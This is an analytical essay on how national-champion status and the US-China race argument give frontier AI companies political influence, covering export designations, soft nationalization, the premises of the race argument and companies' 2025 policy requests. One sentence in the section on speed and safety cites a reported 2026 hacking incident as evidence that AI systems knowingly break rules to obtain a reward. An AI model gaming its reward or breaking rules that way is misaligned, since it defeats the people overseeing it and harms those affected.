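# National champion status and the race with China as sources of AI company influence

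## What a national champion is

A national champion is a private company that the state favours in policy and whose success it treats as a national interest. Governments have backed champions in airlines, steel, telecoms, energy and computing, usually with a foreign competitor in mind. American officials have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence, with China as the competitor. In *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, Stan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen companies as champions to help them win business abroad from Chinese rivals.

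### Two tests

People have used the term loosely for decades. Maincent and Navarro (2006), in *A Policy for Industrial Champions*, a European Commission paper, complained that none of its advocates had clearly defined it. A champion might be a company that is simply large, one that excels regardless of size, or one that can compete in a sector essential to the country, and each definition leads to a different policy. *Europe's Search for Superstar Firms*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, defines national champions as members of an international "Champions League" of leading firms. That definition may work for measuring competitiveness, but it omits the state's role, so a company that has never had government help could qualify. Bill Baer of the Brookings Institution comes closer to the political sense when he describes a champion as a large corporation that gets state support and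 encouragement in the hope that it will compete better globally.

Two tests make this more exact. The first is whether officials want the company itself to prosper for the country's sake, rather than only wanting what it sells. The second is whether they give it special treatment. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) lists forms of such treatment: state aid, government purchasing, access to credit, exemptions from antitrust law, arranged mergers and the blocking of foreign takeovers. Some favours cost the treasury nothing. In 1975, South Korea's President Park made the country's refineries ship their oil in Korean-owned tankers to help Hyundai's shipyards through a slump.

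A company has to pass both tests to be a national champion. A president who praises a company in speeches but treats it like any other has not made it a champion. A senator who wins a tax break for an employer back home hasn't done so either, because the tax break doesn't require anyone to believe that the nation's standing depends on that employer.

Pan American World Airways passed both. According to Baer, the US government supported the airline mostly through good routes, mail contracts, military transport work and limits on foreign airlines' access to the United States, rather than through direct subsidies, and officials regarded the company as a tool of foreign policy. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and Pan Am collapsed in 1991. Baer blames the years of protection for leaving it unable to compete, which is plausible, though the airline had other troubles by then, including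 the Lockerbie bombing of 1988.

### Companies that look similar

A state-owned enterprise may serve the same national purpose as a private champion. In 1967 the British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies and merged them into the British Steel Corporation. The OECD papers and many writers count this as creating a champion. Limiting the term to private companies is more useful for questions about influence, because a private company has shareholders and managers whose interests can differ from the government's. A state-owned enterprise can also become private. Brazil's government founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994.

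An ordinary government contractor sells the state something and fails the first test. Maximus, an American outsourcing company, has run telephone helplines for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Officials want the phones answered and could hire another firm to do it, and no one thinks America becomes stronger in the world when Maximus does well. The distinction is less clear when the state cannot soon find another supplier, a condition best called dependence. By Baer's count, four large firms now dominate American defence contracting. Dependence gives a contractor bargaining power even if no official wants it to do well.

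A company is a monopoly because of its position in a market, whatever the government's attitude to it. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining at the end of the nineteenth century, and the federal government sued and had it broken up in 1911. A company can also be both a monopoly and a national champion. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century with the government's approval, on the argument that a single regulated network could serve everyone.

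The state's concern with a too-big-to-fail bank is that it survives. When Continental Illinois ran out of money in 1984, federal regulators rescued it because they feared what its collapse would do to other banks, not because they wanted it to compete with foreign banks. The OECD's papers from a meeting during the 2009 financial crisis advised governments to rescue only firms essential to the financial system, which is a much narrower reason for help than national success. Maincent and Navarro also separate the two motives in industry. They think backing companies in strategic sectors is open to debate, but keeping "lame ducks" afloat has no economic justification. In practice, a champion may also come to count on rescue, an expectation that economists call a soft budget constraint.

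### One company or a whole industry

A government can favour a single company or a whole industry. In 1968, British ministers used research subsidies to merge several computer makers into International Computers Limited (ICL), which was meant to compete with IBM and failed. The United States supported a whole industry in 2022 with the CHIPS Act, which put $52.7 billion into semiconductor research, manufacturing and training. Baer stresses that Washington did this without relaxing merger control, so the companies it helped still had to compete with one another.

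The difference matters to economists because, according to the OECD papers, industrial policy is more compatible with competition the less it targets particular firms. In 2005, France set up an agency to fund research projects, each led by a big industrial company, but it changed its approach in 2007 and merged the agency into another that helped only small and medium-sized companies.

The difference also matters for political influence. A government that backs an industry can, in principle, let any one company fail, while a government with a single champion has no alternative to it. The contrast weakens when only a handful of companies can make the product, because helping the industry then largely means helping those companies.

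### The frontier AI companies

That is roughly the situation in frontier AI. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models, which write, program and reason across many subjects. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company and makes Gemini; and xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and makes Grok. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, and they quarrel over policy. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) found Anthropic at odds with the others on nearly every issue, from publishing model weights to working for the Pentagon.

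The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, gives several reasons why officials regard these companies' models as strategic. The most immediate is hacking. Anthropic judged its Mythos model better than people at some cybersecurity tasks, held it back from the public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software. By early June reporters had learned that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and protects the government's own, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The armed forces have a broader interest in the models. Anthropic had already put Claude into classified systems, and commanders could come to rely on such models for logistics, targeting and warning of attack. The companies also matter to the economy. Cloud computing contracts, chip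 orders, energy deals and software in daily use tie them to other firms, so trouble at one would spread.

American policy passes the first test for the AI industry as a whole. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on the export of American AI. A Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the order as a national effort to support the American AI industry, and states that US policy is to preserve and extend American leadership in AI. In a statement from the department's International Trade Administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the resulting export programme to "our economic and national security".

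The second test turns on how that programme works. From April to June 2026 American companies could form consortia and propose complete packages, from computing hardware to applications, for sale abroad. The department received 78 applications. The website of the American AI Exports Program calls the approved packages a "menu" for US representatives to put before foreign buyers, and the review that each proposal goes through is for "national interest designation". Designated packages may get priority advocacy from the government, access to federal financing and faster review of export licences, according to the International Trade Administration. By 19 November the department had picked 33 consortia, one of them involving the software company Salesforce, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

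The government has chosen a group of American companies, which it favours over foreign ones and, in export matters, over other American ones. It leaves the chosen companies to compete with each other for business. The United States therefore has a favoured industry and a group of favoured companies within it, but no single champion. This arrangement does not closely resemble either ICL or the CHIPS Act. The value of the favour is hard to judge so soon after the designations, and the department promised only that packages "may" receive these benefits.

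### A company both favoured and punished

Anthropic is hard to classify as a national champion. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, recounts that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, after threatening to use the Defense Production Act (a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private industry) to change its terms of service. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government later put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them once the company had added safeguards. Yet Anthropic was on the list of planned champions that the Journal reported in November.

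The export plan is better evidence that the first test is met than the Pentagon's threat in February, because the plan is meant to increase the named companies' sales. The threat to commandeer the model showed that the Pentagon depended on the product, but the Pentagon was willing to damage the company to get the model on its own terms.

On the second test, the government has not been even-handed. It has acted against Anthropic as a military supplier and, if the plan went ahead as reported, in its favor as an exporter. This suggests that a company can be a champion in one field of policy and an outcast in another at the same time, under the same president. Anthropic would then be a champion in exports, but its status would be less secure than that of a rival in good standing everywhere.

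Favour and control often come together because both rest on the belief that the company matters to the nation. An official who believes this will want to help the company sell abroad, and will also want a say in what it releases and to whom. The companies need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, so they have reasons to put up with supervision. Even the export programme involves control, since the Commerce Secretary can refuse a designation as well as grant one.

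Soft nationalization is growing state control over a company that stays privately owned. The Cairo Review's analysis describes it in stages. First, the government learns what the companies are doing through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next, it requires its consent for some releases. It then draws the companies into classified work and gives them priority for hardware and power. Outright seizure would come only if those measures failed, or in a crisis. This forecast is one analyst's judgement, but events in 2026 fit the earlier stages fairly well. An executive order that summer let companies voluntarily show the government new models 30 days before release, and expressly rejected licensing. Within weeks, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use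 new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Government ownership has also become a possibility. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, had warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading laboratories. The government already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake too, while Anthropic seemed not to have done so. A company might reasonably expect a government that owns its shares to care about their price, so an offer like OpenAI's suggests that state involvement is not purely a burden.

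### Influence within the law

A champion can gain regulatory forbearance, which means a government chooses not to use, or not to create, a power over the company that it would use on others. It can also gain material support, meaning money and its equivalents, such as subsidies, cheap loans, protection from rivals and government shareholdings. It can also gain access, meaning regular opportunities to put its case to officials, which may or may not change their decisions.

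A company can get all of this legally, which makes the resulting influence hard to notice. The influence builds up through many separate decisions, each made by an official with the authority to make it and often for a decent reason. Judges and journalists can recognize an open seizure of power more easily, because it happens on a particular day and breaks the rules. Forbearance is the hardest kind of help to spot, because officials rarely announce that they chose not to write a rule. AT&T's managers ran a public relations campaign for decades, and according to the historian Richard John, as Baer reports his account, it hid the politics behind the company's dominance.

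This kind of influence is also hard to resist. Rivals and citizens who object usually have no illegal act to challenge in court. The losses are spread thinly across taxpayers, competitors and users, while the gains go to a few companies that often know the subject better than the officials who oversee them. The OECD papers describe this problem in older industries, where large incumbents had the resources and knowledge to steer public intervention in their favor. When the foreign rival is China, critics also risk appearing not to care whether their own country wins.

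Officials sometimes favour a company because it has told them something true, and from outside that can look just like favouritism. Lawful influence can also be reversed by lawful means. Congress needed only a statute to end Pan Am's protection, though by then the airline had been protected for decades.

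## The argument from the race with China

The race argument is that the government should restrain American AI companies less, or help them more, because China would otherwise take the lead. It is the usual justification for favouring these companies. Executives, defence officials and politicians of both parties make it, sometimes to support contradictory policies.

### How the argument developed

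In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence noticed immediately. Transformer's critical history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, relays a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) According to the report, Altman said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, and one official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

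Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument in April 2018 to defend his company against a break-up. Senators had called him to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes he took with him, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was then a social network that sold advertising. The argument did not depend on anything specific to AI, and any large company with a Chinese rival could have made it.

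The federal National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official standing in 2021. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Up to this point, officials had mostly used the argument to justify spending at home and holding China back.

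Opponents of AI regulation used the argument more after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 had proved Trump right to revoke the order.

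The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", made the argument national policy. The plan describes the United States in its first line as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares the contest to the space race. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, discouraged states from passing AI laws, and promised faster approval of data centres and more government purchasing. Several AI companies had used similar language in their submissions to the White House.

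People have used the argument to support opposite policies on chip exports. Biden's officials thought winning meant reaching AGI first, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Sacks thought it meant getting the world to run on American technology, so he favoured selling more chips abroad. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed with Sacks.

### Five premises

Abiri, a law professor, calls the deregulatory version of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He identifies three assumptions behind it, the middle three in this list. The first and last connect the argument to China and to particular companies.

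1. China seeks the same prize as the United States.
2. A lead, once gained, would last.
3. Regulation costs speed that matters.
4. Speed adds more to national security than oversight does.
5. The nation's lead is the same thing as the lead of its present AI companies.

Arguing that the government should be lenient with these companies requires all five, but arguing only that it should help them doesn't require the two about regulation and oversight.

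### What China wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI as a contest. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. It is less clear what Chinese leaders hope to win. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley assume the prize is AGI, or a superintelligence far beyond human ability, and that the first country to build it will dominate the others.

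Beijing's published plans suggest a different aim. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI only as something China will "explore" ways to develop. The government also has not centralised the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He had argued earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because they have fewer chips.

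Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, concludes from evidence of this kind that the race began as a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately. He also fears that the fiction could come true, because Beijing may feel compelled to race if it thinks Washington is already doing so. Transformer's history draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent.

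Those who think the rivalry is real have several replies. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, agree that it is misleading to picture a sprint to AGI, but they count at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into national security organisations, into the economy and into other countries' technology. On this view, China can be a serious rival without wanting superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, describes Beijing's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models, catching up in chips over about a decade, and winning by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons before America does.

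Others expect China's aims to change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made him a leading advocate of racing, thought China would be a formidable competitor once its leaders took AGI seriously. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba already say they are pursuing AGI. We can also learn little about secret plans from published ones, and even Rendall and his co-authors say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

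The public record supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is about a race to superintelligence, but it does not show that the wider rivalry is invented. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though according to some analysts in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), this was not the only reason for the companies' progress. Companies that make this much effort clearly want to catch up, whatever the Politburo thinks about AGI.

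### How big the lead is and whether it would last

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Every model that topped its index in that period was American. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

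The answer also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one set of front-end coding tests. Axios based the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. Kimi K3 did much worse at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based that finding on only one benchmark of 41 tasks.

The gap looks smaller in percentages, but a few points on a leaderboard can take months of research to make up. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Stanford's previous report put the lead at 1.7% in February 2025, so it may have grown slightly, if the two figures are comparable. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest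 on record, which does not fit either Stanford figure. A month later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

All these comparisons use released models, so the true gap was probably wider while Anthropic was withholding Mythos.

The American lead in computing is much larger. Astral Codex Ten puts it at about ten to one in total computing power, which Alexander thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion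 in China, not counting spending by the Chinese state.

A lead of only seven months, despite so large an advantage in resources, is evidence that AI knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson think that the release itself helped DeepSeek by proving that the approach worked. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish, change jobs and build on open-weight models, and when spies steal it. Some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have been harder to copy because they depend on factories and on practical knowledge that nobody writes down.

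The United States has kept its lead for more than three years, so the lead is durable in a sense, but no particular capability has stayed exclusively American for long. A country that gave up safety rules for speed would therefore gain some months with each new capability, and would have to keep developing new capabilities quickly to stay ahead.

Self-improvement could change this. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a small lead would grow instead of shrinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces this idea through the writings of people who hold it. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and an Anthropic pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Arbel and Tokson, however,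 expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds it plausible that a lead could become permanent. The possibility is less remote than it was, since coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues consider arguably an early stage of self-improvement. So far, though, the gap has not widened as the theory predicts.

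### What regulation costs

In June 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks warned that overregulation could make America lose its AI lead, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Whether regulation could have that effect depends on the specific rules.

Alexander worked out the cost of the safety bills under most discussion in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Two nonprofits that did similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion:

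- $25 million ÷ $25 billion = 1/1,000, or 0.1% of the cost of training. At $75 billion it would be 1/3,000.
- People who worked at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%.
- Later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
- An American developer that could train a model ten times bigger than China's best could then train one 10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times bigger.

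If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, as Alexander believes, and computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss is three to six days. His inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to threaten the American lead. He adds that selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about two to one. An official who opposes safety tests because of the race but supports those sales has mistaken the smaller effect for the larger one.

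The estimate covers light rules on a few rich companies. Alexander is more worried about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions. Such a law could slow AI adoption across the economy, where he expects China to compete hardest.

Delay may also matter more than money. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months for a security assessment. Abiri fairly cites the case as evidence that China regulates AI too, but an approval process that slow could use up nearly all of the present seven-month American lead in released models. A fixed 30-day wait before each release would use up only about a seventh of that lead, and less of the lead in research, because developers could keep training the next model in the meantime.

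Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation. His evidence comes mostly from other industries, and some of it is weak. British financial start-ups that completed a supervised testing programme attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers, but a regulator had selected them for the programme, so they may have been better companies to begin with. The case against the premise holds without this claim, because the rules under discussion for frontier developers were cheap to comply with.

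### Whether speed makes a country safer

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth stated this premise openly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely what an AI system does matches what people want from it. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

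Stronger countries can often deter weaker ones, and a hostile government with much better AI could break into networks that nobody else knew were vulnerable. Abiri defines the argument's premise as the belief that each month of speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk from oversight, which makes the premise easier to attack than it should be. A sensible advocate would say only that some rules reduce security more than they improve it.

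The critics mainly argue that AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. If China or a criminal group can have the same capability within months, a developer that rushes out a model able to help with hacking or biological weapons gives its own country a brief advantage but leaves it facing a lasting danger. Arbel and Tokson add that each side may interpret the other's hurry as preparation for attack. Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about losing control of AI systems. They think a race would leave less time for safety research, and they cite METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

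Oversight can also protect a lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they secure unreleased models against theft, which would erase the advantage they had hurried to gain.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos depended on both speed and restraint. Because the company was ahead, the organisations it chose could look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. An immediate public release would have removed that benefit. The premise is plausible for a slow licensing system that covers every model, but it looks wrong for tests of a few dangerous abilities and for protection against theft.

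### Whose lead it is

Zuckerberg's notes were based on the assumption that what was bad for Facebook was bad for America. The frontier AI companies' version of this assumption has some merit. They employ the researchers, control the computing power and have built every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. The government has no laboratory that could replace them, so a law that crippled all of them would probably end the American lead.

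A measure that hurts only one American company need not weaken the country's lead. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, and the United States kept its lead. Arbel and Tokson note that the companies now change places on the leaderboards from month to month, so an American rival would often be ready to take over from one that fell behind.

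China's strength may also come from having many AI companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. One could conclude from this that the United States needs more competitors, and that antitrust enforcement could help provide them. That is at least as reasonable as the conclusion an advocate of the race argument could draw, that the country must keep all three of its champions.

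A company's interests can also conflict with the country's lead. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China. Meta released its Llama models openly, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on them. The release may have been good for science and for Meta, but it helped a Chinese competitor, and Zuckerberg had said that breaking up his company would do the same. The premise that the company's interests match the country's is the least defended of the five, perhaps because people who talk about "America" winning seldom have to specify which companies they mean.

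### A lead that buys time for safety

Some people want the United States to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the country had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead when AI became dangerous and spend the time on alignment. He thought it could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related plan the same year, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips.

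In this version of the argument, a lead over China is useful only if some of it is used for safety. Its supporters can therefore consistently favour testing, protection against theft and even compulsory delays. Amodei called for legislation of this kind in 2026. Supporters also need not see safety rules as a handicap that helps China, because the lead is meant to provide the time those rules take.

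Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack rather than let a rival reach superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also requires a government that would slow down, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Another difficulty is that a developer seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it can't use the national lead to slow down on its own. Only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could make them all slow down.

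This version supports more regulation but still treats the companies' lead as a national goal. Officials who accept it have reason to protect the companies from Chinese competition, give them access to chips and power, and worry when one of them is in trouble. It can justify champion status as well as the deregulatory version can, and it may appeal to people who would distrust a plain request for fewer rules.

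### If only some premises hold

The best reading of the public evidence is that China is a serious rival but isn't determined to build superintelligence. If that is right, the rivalry is enough to justify guarding against espionage, restricting chip exports, funding research and helping hospitals and factories adopt AI, but not treating AI developers leniently.

If leads are also short, the months a country gains by deregulating are an ordinary benefit, and officials can weigh them against the risks as they would for a new drug or aircraft. Arbel and Tokson recommend this approach. If self-improvement could make a lead permanent, each month becomes far more valuable. Each precaution does too, because a mistake might also be permanent, so officials can't tell from the stakes alone whether the extra time or the precaution matters more.

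If rules for frontier developers impose little burden, a country can adopt them and still lead. The race is then no reason to reject them, even if a lead would last and China is pursuing the same goal. The argument still applies to burdensome rules, such as those that cause long approval delays or require paperwork from every small user of AI.

If every premise of the argument holds except the one that equates the nation with its present companies, the government should support what any American developer could use, such as electricity, chips, research and skilled immigration. It could still fine, prosecute or break up a particular company, provided that others could carry on its work. Zuckerberg's conclusion in 2018 depended more on equating the nation with its present companies than on any other premise.

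## Regulatory forbearance

The government could have used antitrust law against Facebook in 2018, and Zuckerberg's notes included a reason not to. Holding back for that reason would be regulatory forbearance. Forbearance requires a decision, so the term doesn't apply when officials never considered acting. It also implies a comparison with how the same officials would treat a company without a Chinese rival, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can instead compare what companies requested with what they got, and then look for simpler explanations of the result.

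Deregulation removes a rule for everyone it covers. In September 2025 the White House science office asked in the Federal Register which federal rules and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Repealing one of those would be deregulation. A waiver is closer to forbearance, because the rule stays in force for everybody else. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the bill a mechanism for broad deregulation. It would become one if officials granted nearly every application.

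No federal law dealt with frontier models when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI benefited from that gap, though no official intended it to. Such a gap becomes forbearance if legislators consider a rule and drop it to help the companies.

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. An official can forbear for an honest reason without being captured. Capture may also lead a regulator to write more rules, if they keep new competitors out.

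### What three companies requested in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal office test their models in return for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI vice president who signed the proposal, told reporters that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year, although most bills never become law. As an example of a law to override, it cited California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had already vetoed.

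Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for an override, but did not offer testing in exchange. Google wanted copyright and privacy exceptions for training data, and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. Anthropic (2025) mostly asked the government to do more, including keeping the AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tested models, and tightening controls on chip exports. It also thought developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical national security risks emerged.

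By early December 2026 the main requests had fared as follows.

| Request in March 2025 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Congress has not passed one |
| Voluntary testing by a federal office | All three | Five companies have agreed to it |
| Official support for fair use in AI training | OpenAI, Google | President Trump spoke in favour; courts have differed |
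| No developer liability for customers' misuse | Google | No federal law; a Senate draft would create a duty of care |
| Continued access to a procedure for cancelling bad patents | Google | The Patent Office made the procedure harder to use |
| Looser limits on selling chips to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | The Commerce Department abandoned the main rule in May 2025 |
| Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, made for the Chinese market | Anthropic | The government restricted sales in April 2025 and relented in July |
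| Required tests if evidence of serious danger emerged | Anthropic | No federal law requires them |

The companies did best where the administration could act alone and already agreed with them, and worse where they needed Congress or the courts. There were exceptions, since the administration could have granted Google's patent request and Anthropic's chip request by itself but did not. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) noted at the time that the companies disagreed with one another, so no policy could have satisfied them all. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised the plan on permits, federal use of AI and testing but regretted that it did not do more to make developers report publicly on safety.

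The government got access to test AI models without giving any of the companies the protection from state law that OpenAI had sought in return. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in letting CAISI examine models before release.

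### The override of state laws

Congress often overrides state laws, but it usually replaces them with a federal rule. The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without adding any federal safety rules. That made it an unusually pure attempt at forbearance, which Congress would have imposed on the states. Abiri recounts that its proponents warned the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

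On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Still, the race argument did not unite the Republicans, who controlled both houses and the presidency. Conservatives who disliked regulation faced opposition from others who disliked federal interference. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in her home state of Tennessee, and many Republican governors objected to losing their powers.

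Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get an override into the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' federal broadband money, and directed officials to draft legislation for a national standard. But a president can't cancel state laws by order, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that an override would take an act of Congress.

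The administration also applied pressure informally, with White House officials reportedly calling Republican legislators in Missouri and Tennessee in April 2026 to ask them to weaken AI bills. The pressure had limited effect. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

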